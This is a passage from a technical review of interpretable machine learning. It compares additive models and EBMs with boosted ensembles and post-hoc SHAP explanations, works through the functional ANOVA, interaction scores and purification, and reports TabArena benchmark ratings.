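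They then tested whether the scores could help detect faults while a model is in use. Using data from 147,000 hospital procedures, they trained a model on the first year to predict how long a procedure would take, and simulated its use over the next three years. Partway through, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but when they used the same method to divide the error among the inputs, the score for room 6 jumped at the moment of the swap. The method also exposed a real fault that nobody had known about, a temporary problem in the hospital's records that affected the input for general anesthesia. This discovery is some of the best evidence for the approach. However, the people who made the discovery had also built the tool, and they did not check whether the curves of an additive model would have revealed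 the fault too.

### Ranked lists and changing models

A small loss of average accuracy can matter a lot when an organization acts only on the cases at the top of a list. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) describes a mental health team that could reach 200 people at a time and housing inspectors who could visit about 300 buildings a month. The useful measure for them is precision at the top, which for the mental health team is the share of the 200 people on its list who needed help.

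In a made-up city, 500 of 10,000 people will have a crisis. One model places 100 of the 500 in its top 200. Another places only 60 there and puts the other 40 between ranks 201 and 400, while the two rankings otherwise agree. Their AUCs differ by less than 0.004, because AUC counts 4.75 million pairs of people and these swaps change fewer than 16,000 of them. Yet a team that can reach only 200 people would reach 40 fewer people in need with the second model. Differences of a few thousandths looked negligible in the pneumonia comparison, but they might matter to a team like this one. The model that does better at the top could just as well be a readable one as an ensemble. Amarasinghe and colleagues call for tests of this question but don't report a gap of their own.

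Explaining afterwards is also convenient. LIME and the general form of SHAP work with any model, so a team can replace its forest with a boosted ensemble or a neural network and keep the same display for its users. Adding the explanation doesn't change how the model is trained, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. Readable models, by contrast, often need carefully prepared inputs. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of work when the data combine jail bookings, ambulance calls and mental health files, each counted over several periods. Hoadley's experience at Fair, Isaac suggests that the work can be worthwhile. Engineers turned 24 monthly bills and payments into hundreds of meaningful inputs, such as the number of times a customer had fallen two months behind, and got models that lawyers and regulators could approve.

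### Reliability in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London defends accurate black boxes on different grounds. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still not sure why lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because theory held that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. London concludes that when causes are this poorly understood, careful testing should count for more than an account of the mechanism. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this position reliabilism and says its central demand is that predictive models be judged by the same standards as other medical interventions, preferably in randomized trials.

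London draws a different lesson from the asthma case than Caruana does. The model was sound for predicting deaths under the usual care, so London recommends approving each model only for the tasks on which someone has tested it. London also warns that people who can see how a readable model reaches its predictions may mistake its associations for causes and act on them.

This argument supports using accurate black boxes, but gives little support to the explanations people attach to them. If a trial has shown that a model helps patients, a list of SHAP values adds nothing to that evidence.

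Grote replies that a drug that works in a well-designed trial will often work in another hospital, whereas a predictive model can fail there because the staff label data differently or treat other kinds of patients. One system detected diabetic eye disease better than eye specialists during its development, but in a Thai hospital many of the images were unusable because of poor lighting. Data in tables can also differ between hospitals. If another hospital had recorded normal heart rates as numbers instead of as zero, the pneumonia model would have received values that were not in its training data.

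The asthma fault also shows the limits of testing alone. A test on held-out records would have missed it, and a trial in which the model helped decide whom to admit could have exposed it only by putting patients with asthma at risk. The researchers found it by reading a rule. London would answer that they should have asked whether the data suited the decision before fitting a model. That is good advice, but it is easier to think of the question after seeing a strange result.

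### Doubts about both sides

Lipton objects to the word "interpretable". People who ask for interpretable models may want grounds for trust, clues about causes, assurance that a model will work in new conditions, useful information for a decision, or proof of fair treatment. A model can serve one of these aims and fail another. If trust only means confidence that a model performs well, then enough accuracy can provide it without anyone needing to read the model.

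Lipton also separates three senses of transparency. A person might be able to work through the whole model, understand each part on its own, or know how the training procedure behaves. In the readmission model of Caruana and colleagues, a person can understand each term because it is a graph, but can't work through all of the more than 4,000 terms. Human experts aren't transparent in any of these senses, since nobody can inspect a doctor's brain. Doctors give their reasons afterwards, much as LIME and SHAP produce explanations of a black box's predictions.

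This ambiguity affects the dispute because the two sides use "interpretable" differently. Rudin calls a model interpretable when its form is simple enough for people to follow. Lundberg and colleagues call a model interpretable if people can understand how it uses its inputs, and they count boosted trees as better than a linear model when the trees pick out the right inputs. Both claims can be true. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) respond to the confusion with a theory of what the word means.

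Maya Krishnan doubts that a better definition would help. *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that people have mistaken interpretability, one possible solution, for the problem itself, and should discuss the ends they want to reach. For example, they could check for discrimination in lending by comparing approval and default rates across groups, or test safety by running a trial. Defenders of readable models can answer that such tests only cover the faults people think of. Nobody in the 1990s would have tested whether chest pain protected pneumonia patients, and Caruana's team found that pattern by looking through the graphs. Lundberg's team can make the same reply, since nobody had thought to test the anesthesia records.

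Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods are unlikely to help doctors judge a prediction about an individual patient. They recommended thorough validation instead and warned against requiring explanations before a model can be used. They did think explanations could help people check how a model behaves overall.

Grote describes a similar problem with medical images. A heatmap shows a doctor which part of an image to look at, but not what to look for. If the model relies on something unfamiliar, the doctor cannot tell whether that is a discovery or an error. With tabular data, a list of SHAP values may show that a blood test added 15 points to a patient's risk, but the doctor still has to decide whether it should have. An additive model's curve leaves the doctor with the same decision, though it does show how the risk changes at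 other values of the test.

Grote reports that Boris Babic and colleagues advise health professionals to be wary of explanations added to black boxes and to focus on whether the model is safe and effective. HealthExec covered their paper in *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but does not extend it to all medical systems that lack explanations.

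Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that researchers cannot establish a model's interpretability by looking at its form and have to measure what people do with it, as they tried to do in their apartment-price experiments. Amarasinghe and colleagues make a related demand for public policy, where they list five uses for explanations: finding bugs, persuading officials to adopt a model, deciding whether to act on a prediction, choosing what action to take, and helping people contest a decision. They found no well-designed study with real users that had confirmed the value of any method, including readable models, for any of these uses.

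Both camps can reply that a short experiment may test the wrong people, since a volunteer who spends minutes with a model has less reason to look for faults than an engineer who will be held responsible for it. But this objection does not show how the right people would perform. Amarasinghe and colleagues agree that paid online volunteers are poor substitutes for social workers or police supervisors, and conclude that researchers should test the social workers and supervisors.

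### Where the three positions part

The parties disagree about how large the accuracy gap is and what causes it. Breiman thought it existed because natural processes are complicated and need complicated models. Rudin blames weak methods for finding simple models, and expects almost no gap on noisy tabular data once those methods improve. Comparing carefully tuned models of both kinds on many noisy datasets could decide between them. The doubters would also ask which errors the comparison counts. A difference of one percentage point means 1,000 more mistakes among 100,000 patients, but a hospital also needs to know which patients are affected and whether a doctor would have caught the mistakes.

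They also disagree about how much it matters that an explanation is inexact. Rudin does not trust an explanation that sometimes departs from its model. Lundberg and colleagues accept a loss of detail in return for scores with known properties. London can tolerate a poor explanation as long as nobody treats it as evidence that the model works, while Grote worries that doctors will treat it that way. How much accuracy an explanation needs probably depends on its use. An engineer watching for a broken data feed only needs a score that changes when the feed breaks. A loan applicant who pays off a debt because it came first in a list of factors needs the list to be right about how the model would respond to the payment.

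Rudin expects people who can read a model to question and correct it, as the power engineers in New York did. Lundberg and colleagues expect developers to use attributions to find faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues want such benefits measured before anyone assumes them, and their apartment-price results are evidence against assuming that people will check a model because they can read it. If people catch no more errors with a readable model than with an explained ensemble, the argument for the readable model will have to rest on its accuracy, how easily it can be repaired, and people's right to see the rule that decided their case.

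## How each kind of model represents interactions between inputs

*Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) attributes the lower accuracy of additive models, compared with ensembles, mostly to the interactions they leave out. If the hour of day affects bike rentals differently on working days and days off, a single curve for the hour averages the two patterns and is wrong on both kinds of day. Formulas, trees, pair surfaces and SHAP scores can all reflect such a joint effect, but they show different parts of it.

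### Single effects and joint effects

The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) divides a function into an average, an effect for each input alone, an effect for each pair, and so on up to one effect that involves every input. With three independent inputs, the first few parts are:

f₀ = E[f]

f₁(x₁) = E[f | x₁] − f₀

f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = E[f | x₁, x₂] − f₁ − f₂ − f₀

f₁₂₃(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f − f₁₂ − f₁₃ − f₂₃ − f₁ − f₂ − f₃ − f₀

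E[f | x₁] is the average output when x₁ is known and the other inputs vary. At each step, we take the average output for a group of known inputs and subtract the effects of all smaller groups within it. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) gives the same rule as one formula for any group S, where T runs over all groups inside S, including the empty group and S itself:

f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · E[f | x_T]

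The interaction is everything from the pair effects upwards. Take two independent inputs that equal 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂. The average output is 1.5. When x₁ = 1, the output averages 2.5, so the effect of x₁ alone is 1. The other parts follow by subtraction:

| x₁ | x₂ | f | Average | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Pair effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 |
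| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |

The product term contributes 2 at (1, 1), but the pair effect there is 0.5. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 when x₂ = 0 and 3 when x₂ = 1. The average rise of 2 counts as the effect of x₁ alone, and the pair effect includes only departures from that average.

An additive model can therefore capture much of an interaction. The best one for f keeps the average and the two single effects, so it predicts −0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5 and misses each true value by 0.5. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, describe the same outcome when they fit additive curves to a neural network's predictions. The curves capture the part of an interaction that a sum can represent and leave the rest as a residual. For independent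 inputs, the variances of the parts add up to the variance of f. Here the single effects account for 2 of the total variance of 2.25, or 89%, and the pair effect accounts for the other 11%.

An additive model can also miss a product entirely. Let g = x₁x₂, where each input is independently −1 or 1 with equal chance. The average of g is zero whichever value x₁ takes, and the same is true for x₂. Both single effects are therefore zero and the pair effect is the whole function, so the best additive model has two flat curves and always predicts zero.

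### The choice of reference distribution

The averages depend on the reference distribution, which specifies how often each combination of inputs occurs. If x₂ equals 1 in 90% of rows instead of half, the formula for f stays the same, but at (1, 1) the effect of x₁ rises from 1 to 1.4, the effect of x₂ falls from 1 to 0.2, and the pair effect falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Because x₂ is now almost always 1, the average effect of x₁ already includes most of the boost it gets from x₂. Two hospitals with different patients could therefore correctly report different single effects for the same model.

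An analyst can also compare each case with one fixed baseline instead of a distribution. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the parts of f at (1, 1) are 1, 1 and 2, which match the terms of the formula. So the size of the interaction at that point is 0.5, 0.1 or 2, depending on the comparison.

When inputs are correlated, researchers must also choose how to average over the unknown ones. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) contrasts two methods. A marginal decomposition, which researchers call "true to the model", draws the unknown inputs from the whole dataset, regardless of the known inputs. A conditional decomposition, called "true to the data", draws them only from cases that match the known inputs. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) distinguishes another version, which draws each unknown input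 separately and so also ignores correlations among the unknown inputs.

The choice between a marginal and a conditional decomposition can determine whether an interaction appears at all. Suppose a model computes x₁ + x₂, where each input is 0 or 1 with equal chance but the two always match. The marginal decomposition gives each input an effect of 0.5 at (1, 1) and finds no interaction. In the conditional decomposition, learning that x₁ = 1 also reveals that x₂ = 1, so each input gets an effect of 1, and a pair effect of −1 corrects the double counting. In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) call this kind of interaction redundancy, and they use the term synergy for inputs that have more effect together than separately. A conditional pair effect therefore does not prove that the model does more than add the two inputs.

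### How SHAP divides a joint effect

With M inputs, the average over orderings that gives the SHAP score of input i becomes a sum over sets:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, v(S) is again the expected output when only S is known, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs there are two orderings, so both weights are ½, and at (1, 1) the score of x₁ in the first example is

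½ · (2.5 − 1.5) + ½ · (4 − 2.5) = 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25

By symmetry x₂ also gets 1.25, and together with the average of 1.5 the two scores add up to the output of 4. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, show where such numbers come from. For independent inputs, SHAP splits every part of the functional ANOVA equally among the inputs involved:

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ · (pair effects with i) + ⅓ · (triple effects with i) + …

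So 1.25 is the input's own effect of 1 plus 0.25, half of the pair effect of 0.5. Likewise, the 30 points that SHAP assigned to diabetes in the patient who also had high blood pressure were 20 points for diabetes itself plus 10 points, half of a 20-point joint effect.

Nobody can recover the parts of this sum from the scores of a single case. For example, the additive function 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 1 has the same average as f, the same output at (1, 1) and the same two scores of 1.25, so those scores alone can't show whether the inputs act separately or together. Enouen and Liu prove more generally that SHAP scores are enough to answer every question about a class of models only if none of those models contains an interaction. They suggest training an additive model on the same data and being wary of SHAP if that model cannot match the black box.

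Scores for many cases reveal more about interactions than scores for one case. In the first example, x₁ = 1 receives 1.25 when x₂ = 1 but 0.75 when x₂ = 0, so a plot of the scores has dots at two heights above the same value of x₁. For g, the product of inputs valued −1 or 1, even the sign changes, and x₁ = 1 receives +0.5 when x₂ = 1 but −0.5 when x₂ = −1. A doctor who saw one patient's score of +0.5 might conclude that this value raises the risk, when it lowers the risk just as often. The spread of scores shows that x₁ interacts with another input, but the reader has to color the dots by the other inputs to find out which one.

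The equal split matches many people's idea of fairness. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 online workers a small tree in which the risk of a disease was high only for people with both a fever and a cough. They asked the workers to divide a 60-point rise between the two symptoms, and the most common answer was an equal split. But the workers could see the tree, so we cannot tell from their answers whether people who see only two equal scores would realize that neither symptom matters by itself.

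### Products in a formula

In f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, a reader can see which inputs interact and work out that one more unit of x₁ adds 1 + 2x₂ to f. But the coefficient of x₁ is easy to misread, because it gives the effect of x₁ only when x₂ is zero, which is half the average effect in these data. If no row has x₂ near zero, the coefficient describes a case that doesn't occur in the data.

The same function can also appear in forms that suggest different stories:

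- x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂
- 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) − 0.5
- 2(x₁ + 0.5)(x₂ + 0.5) − 0.5

All three equations give the same output for every pair of inputs. The second has larger single-input terms than the first, and the third has none. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that any linear model with a product term can be rewritten this way, and that centering both inputs on zero does not always settle which version to use. A symbolic regression program could return any of the three, and a reader who judged each input by its own coefficient would get a different answer from each equation.

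Whether two inputs interact can depend on the scale of the output. The logarithm of x₁x₂ is log x₁ + log x₂, so a model that predicts log prices can treat size and price per square meter as separate effects. Conversely, additive models for yes-or-no outcomes add up log-odds, which can produce interactions in the probabilities. Suppose a patient's log-odds start at −3 and two conditions add 2 each. The probability rises from 5% to 27% with one condition and to 73% with both, so the second condition adds about twice as many percentage points as the first. A doctor who thinks in percentages would see an interaction that the model's curves don't show.

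Longer formulas can combine any number of inputs, but they quickly get harder to read. In the two-input formula that de Franca and colleagues set as a target for symbolic regression, both inputs appear in both the numerator and the denominator. It is easy to see that they interact, but most readers would have to plot the formula to find out where raising x₁ raises the output.

### Splits in a tree

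A tree represents an interaction by testing different inputs along one path. For f, it could test x₁ first and then x₂ in both branches, giving four leaves with the values 0, 1, 1 and 4. In one branch x₂ adds 1, and in the other it adds 3. The reader has to compare the branches to see the interaction, because the tests alone do not show it. A tree for the sum x₁ + x₂ has the same tests, but its leaves are 0, 1, 1 and 2.

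The depth of the trees in a boosted ensemble limits how many inputs can interact. If each tree makes only one test, the ensemble is an additive model. Trees two tests deep can represent interactions between up to two inputs, and trees six tests deep can represent interactions among up to six. The joint effect of any two inputs is spread over many trees, so counting how often they appear on the same path is a poor way to find interactions. When Lou and colleagues tried this on synthetic data, the pairs that often shared a path did not correspond well to the true interactions.

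Fitting programs can have trouble with pure interactions too. On g, splitting the data by x₁ leaves an average of zero on both sides, so it does not reduce the error. A program that chooses one split at a time therefore ranks x₁ no higher than an irrelevant input, even though a second split on x₂ would then remove all the error. An ensemble may still find the pattern if some of its trees happen to split on x₁ or x₂.

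SHAP interaction values recover pair effects from an ensemble without anyone reading its trees. The pair scores that Lundberg and colleagues offer alongside their single scores start from this difference, averaged over sets S of other inputs:

v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S)

For f at (1, 1), S can only be empty, and the difference is 4 − 2.5 − 2.5 + 1.5 = 0.5. Half goes to each input, and what remains of the SHAP score counts as the input's own effect. The result is a small table in place of two numbers:

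| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0.25 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1.25. A reader can use the table to distinguish f from the additive function with the same SHAP scores, because the additive function's table would have zeros off the diagonal.

This table mixes effects involving three or more inputs into its entries for pairs and individual inputs, just as the single scores mix in pair effects. For example, if a model multiplies three independent inputs, each −1 or 1, its output at (1, 1, 1) is 1, and all of it is a three-way effect. The formula nevertheless gives each pair a joint effect of 0.5 and each input an individual effect of −1/6. These add up to the right output, but they wrongly suggest that each input lowers the prediction by itself.

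The remedy is to compute scores for triples and larger groups. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) defines a whole sequence of explanations, which starts with ordinary SHAP scores, adds one order at a time and ends with a complete decomposition of the function. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, compute interaction scores of any order for tree ensembles in a single pass through each tree. The number of scores soon becomes the bigger obstacle:

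| Inputs | Single scores | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 91 | 364 |
| 46 (the pneumonia data) | 46 | 1,035 | 15,180 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

Each set of scores covers one patient or applicant. Lundberg, Erion and Lee compute the scores for single inputs in 0.08 seconds per case for an ensemble of 1,000 trees with 100 inputs. Scores for pairs of inputs take longer, roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. A computer can produce all 4,950 pair scores within seconds or minutes, but a loan officer will only look at the largest few.

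### Pair surfaces in an EBM

An EBM is readable only if it has few pair surfaces, so the program has to choose among the pairs. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, for example, had ten surfaces out of a possible 1,035. The method that Lou and colleagues designed for this choice, called FAST, works as follows:

1. Fit the single curves first and calculate the errors that remain.
2. For each pair of inputs, cut the range of each input in two, which makes four quadrants.
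3. Predict the remaining error in each quadrant by its average there, and measure how much squared error is left.
4. Try all positions for the two cuts and keep the best result for that pair.
5. Rank the pairs, then fit full surfaces for those at the top of the list.

On g, the single curves are flat, so the errors in step 1 equal the outputs. Cutting each input once between −1 and 1 then gives four quadrants with averages of 1, −1, −1 and 1, which leaves no error. Because the method considers both cuts together, it finds the pure interaction that a tree built one split at a time could miss.

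FAST, which ranks pairs of inputs by how strongly they seem to interact, can choose the wrong pairs. On a synthetic function of ten inputs with 11 interacting pairs, it ranked ten of them at the top but placed a false pair above the eleventh. It took about ten seconds, while the most accurate rival method took almost a week. With 100 inputs, FAST needed a million rows or more to produce a reasonably good ranking. Correlated inputs also cause mistakes. If x₁ interacts with x₂, and x₆ closely follows x₁, then x₆ and x₂ appear to interact as well. Lou and colleagues found that the false pair's estimated effect shrank once the model fitted it together with the true pair's, so a false pair at the top of the ranking won't necessarily mislead readers of the final model. That was one simulated case, and with real data nobody knows which of two near-identical inputs is the one that interacts.

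A heatmap shows the whole shape of two inputs' joint effect, including regions where it changes sign, which no single coefficient or score can do. But it can't show an effect that depends on three inputs together. For example, if the output is the product of three inputs that are each −1 or 1, every single-input curve and every two-input surface is flat. In *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026) propose a model that includes such effects and measures how much of its output can't be shown with curves or two-input surfaces.

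### Why surfaces need purifying

A model with curves and surfaces can also describe the same function in contradictory ways. Here are four versions of f. For each curve, the two numbers are its heights at 0 and at 1:

| Version | Constant | Curve of x₁ | Curve of x₂ | Surface at (0,0) | at (0,1) | at (1,0) | at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
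| C | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Purified | 1.5 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Every version gives the outputs 0, 1, 1 and 4. A reader of version A would say that the two inputs reinforce each other, while version B appears to show a penalty whenever either input is present. In version C, neither input matters alone. Lengerich and colleagues illustrate this with the logical operations AND and OR, which look like different interactions but reduce to the same checkerboard pattern with opposite signs once each input's separate effect is removed.

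Their remedy, purification, moves everything that one input can explain from the surface to that input's curve. On version A, with all four combinations equally common, it goes like this:

1. The surface averages 0 where x₁ = 0 and 1 where x₁ = 1. Subtract these averages from the surface and add them to the curve of x₁, which becomes 0, 2.
2. The surface now averages −0.5 where x₂ = 0 and 0.5 where x₂ = 1. Move these averages to the curve of x₂, which becomes −0.5, 1.5.
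3. Move the average of each curve, 1 and 0.5, to the constant.

This gives the last row of the table, as does the same procedure applied to version B or C. None of these steps changes a prediction. When some combinations are more common than others, the program must weight the averages and repeat the first two steps, but Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges quickly. The result is the model's functional ANOVA.

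Purification can make a large difference to the effects shown for real models. In an ensemble of trees two tests deep, fitted to California house prices, the surface for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean before purification, but not after. In boosted trees fitted to imitate COMPAS scores, many single effects initially had the opposite sign to those in other additive models, and purification brought them much closer together. Purification changes an EBM less, because an EBM fits its curves before its surfaces. Even so, when Lengerich and colleagues purified an EBM for deaths in intensive care, the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, changed noticeably.

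Purified curves still depend on the reference distribution. Lengerich and colleagues weighted the combinations of inputs in three ways (equally, by their frequency in the data, and by a mixture of the two), and some curves changed noticeably. A reader comparing two purified models therefore needs to know that both used the same weights.

The same ambiguity can distort research on whether ensembles find interactions. An earlier study simulated the effects of gene variants and concluded that random forests were poor at detecting interactions. The outcome was x₁x₂ in one simulation and x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ in another. The purified pair effects are equally strong in both, but the purified single effects are three times as strong in the second. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that the forests did find interactions, mostly between inputs that also had strong effects of their own.

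### Curves that change by region

A surface can be hard to read even after purification, because one input's effect may be spread over its own curve and several heatmaps. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) replaces the surfaces with extra curves on a single plot for each input. A simple condition on other inputs decides which curve applies. In a model of bike rentals, the hour of day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m., the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

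The program finds the regions before it draws the final curves:

1. It trains a black box, by default a boosted ensemble, to learn which inputs interact.
2. For each input whose effect varies a lot from row to row, it grows a small tree on the other inputs, choosing splits that make the effect more uniform within each region.
3. It keeps only the trees that clearly help an additive summary match the black box. An interaction between two inputs tends to produce a tree for each of them, and one is usually enough.
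4. It fits one curve per region to the original data.

The black box does not make the final predictions, but an interaction it fails to learn cannot enter the readable model either.

For f, such a model could give x₁ two curves, one that rises from 0 to 1 when x₂ = 0 and one that rises from 0 to 3 when x₂ = 1. The curve of x₂ would rise from 0 to 1. The effect of x₁ is easy to read, but the curve of x₂ omits part of its effect, because raising x₂ also switches x₁ to its other curve, which adds nothing if x₁ = 0 and 2 if x₁ = 1. The plot marks such a hidden jump with a dotted line and an arrow showing its direction. In the rental model, the effect of temperature changes between 6 and 7 in the morning, so the plot for the hour has a dotted line there, marking a hidden jump of 36 to 334 rentals. A reader can calculate the exact effect of a change that stays on one side of the line, but only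 a range for a change that crosses it.

Each region has two conditions by default, so a curve can express an interaction of three inputs. In a simulation built around an abrupt interaction of this kind, the regional model explained 99% of the variance, while an EBM with pair surfaces explained 71%. When the interaction was a smooth function of two inputs, the EBM did slightly better, because the regional model had to approximate a gradual change with a few separate curves.

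Across 24 real datasets, the regional models needed about eight more curves than a plain additive model, while the EBMs fitted 14 or 15 surfaces. The regional models' plots were simpler, but the models were less accurate than the EBMs on 11 of the datasets and more accurate on one. The regional models' structure also depends somewhat on the sample. When the program refitted each model on five overlapping parts of the data, all five versions used the same conditions for 71% of the inputs.

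In one study, 25 people answered questions about how the prediction would change with the hour, once using regional curves and once using a curve with heatmaps. They got 54% right with the regional curves and 34% with the heatmaps. The study did not balance the order of the two conditions, so practice or fatigue may account for some of the difference. Participants did poorly with both displays, although about half described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning. This group scored 31% with the heatmaps, so even people expected to know heatmaps well struggled to combine several of them into the effect of one input.

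## How additive models compare with ensembles in accuracy

On most public datasets, an EBM predicts slightly worse than well-tuned boosted trees, but on a few its errors are several times as large. Additive models leave out some or all interactions, and they lose more accuracy when those interactions are strong and the data are clean and plentiful enough for an ensemble to learn them.

### TabArena's ratings

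The broadest comparison that includes an EBM is TabArena, a public leaderboard to which researchers keep adding new models. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) went through 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They wanted real prediction problems with 500 to 250,000 training rows, and they rejected duplicates, tables derived from images, and data computed from a deterministic function. The task is to predict a class in 38 of the datasets and a number in the other 13.

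Rudin complained that authors tune their own method carefully and its rivals badly. TabArena's protocol makes such uneven tuning harder. Each adjustable model runs with its default settings and with 200 random configurations, for up to an hour each. The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings for their model. For every configuration, the program splits the training data into eight parts and trains eight models, each with a different part held out for validation. The leaderboard lists three versions of each model: the default, the configuration with the best validation score, and a weighted average of several configurations. The average is usually the most accurate.

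TabArena ranks the models by Elo, the rating system that chess players use. Every dataset serves as a match between each pair of models, and the model with the lower error wins. The ratings summarize all these matches, so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other:

expected win rate of A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss, or 91%. Erickson and colleagues fix the random forest with default settings at 1,000 points. Cheng and colleagues print the full leaderboard as it stood in October 2026. These are some of its ratings, for the averaged version of each model except Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model that runs with default settings:

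| Model | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,410 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,521 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 1,185 | 1,183 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

The EBM scores 81 points above the random forest and should beat it on about 61% of datasets. LightGBM scores 156 points above the EBM and should beat it on about 71%, so the EBM would win on around 15 of 51 datasets. The margins of error for the EBM and the forest are roughly 40 to 50 points, so their order is less certain than LightGBM's lead over both.

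The EBM does much worse on regression than on classification. CatBoost's expected win rate against it is 64% on the classification datasets and 89% on the regression datasets. The EBM also falls slightly behind the random forest on regression. Because there are only 13 regression datasets, the EBM's rating on them could be almost 190 points too high.

People who don't tune their models lose less accuracy by choosing an EBM. With default settings, an EBM scores 1,191 overall, compared with 1,184 for LightGBM and 1,209 for XGBoost. CatBoost is the exception among the boosted trees, scoring 1,361 with its defaults.

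According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), every method in TabArena's top ten in September 2026 was either a tabular foundation model or an automated system that tunes and combines many models. Kumo-Tabular's 703-point lead over the EBM implies a 98% win rate against it. Readable models therefore compare more favorably with boosted trees than with the best available model.

TabArena covers only tables whose rows an analyst can reasonably split at random into training and test data, but hospitals and banks often need predictions for a new site or a later year. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets, includes such cases, and Prior Labs found that tuned neural networks still led there on grouped, temporal and very large data. The BeyondArena leaderboard that Cheng and colleagues print lists 41 methods but no EBM, so it can't show whether additive models lose more or less accuracy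 than ensembles when conditions change.

### From wins to errors

An Elo rating counts wins regardless of size. Suppose one model has an error of 10.0 on every dataset and another has 10.1. The second model loses all 51 matches and ends up rated far below the first, although hardly any user would notice the difference in error. A model that makes ten times as many errors as its rival on a single dataset loses only one match for it.

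The leaderboard's "improvability" column gives the average percentage gap between a model's error and the lowest error any method reached on the same dataset. Over all 51 datasets, the gap is 20.6% for the EBM, 17.1% for LightGBM, 22.7% for the random forest and 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular. By this measure, the EBM is 3.5 percentage points behind LightGBM, which is 12.7 points behind Kumo-Tabular. On the regression datasets, the gap is 16.4% for the EBM and 10.2% for CatBoost.

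The EBM with the highest rating is an average of several EBMs, which raises the question of whether it is still readable. For regression it is. The average of two additive models is

½[f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂)] + ½[h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂)] = ½[f₁(x₁) + h₁(x₁)] + ½[f₂(x₂) + h₂(x₂)]

so a reader still needs only one curve per input. Pair surfaces average in the same way, but if the models chose different pairs, the reader has more surfaces to look at.

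Classification is more complicated because an EBM's curves add up to log-odds, while programs usually average the models' probabilities. If changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 90% in one model, and x₂ does the same in another, their average is 50% when both inputs are 0, 70% when one is 1, and 90% when both are. In log-odds, these are 0, 0.85 and 2.20. Whichever input changes first adds 0.85 and the other adds 1.35, so the average contains an interaction that neither model has. An analyst can avoid this by averaging the log-odds instead. Even TabArena's default EBM combines eight models, so no rating on the leaderboard belongs to a single EBM. Averaging over configurations adds only 34 points to the EBM's rating, which does not change its position much.

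### Results with curves alone

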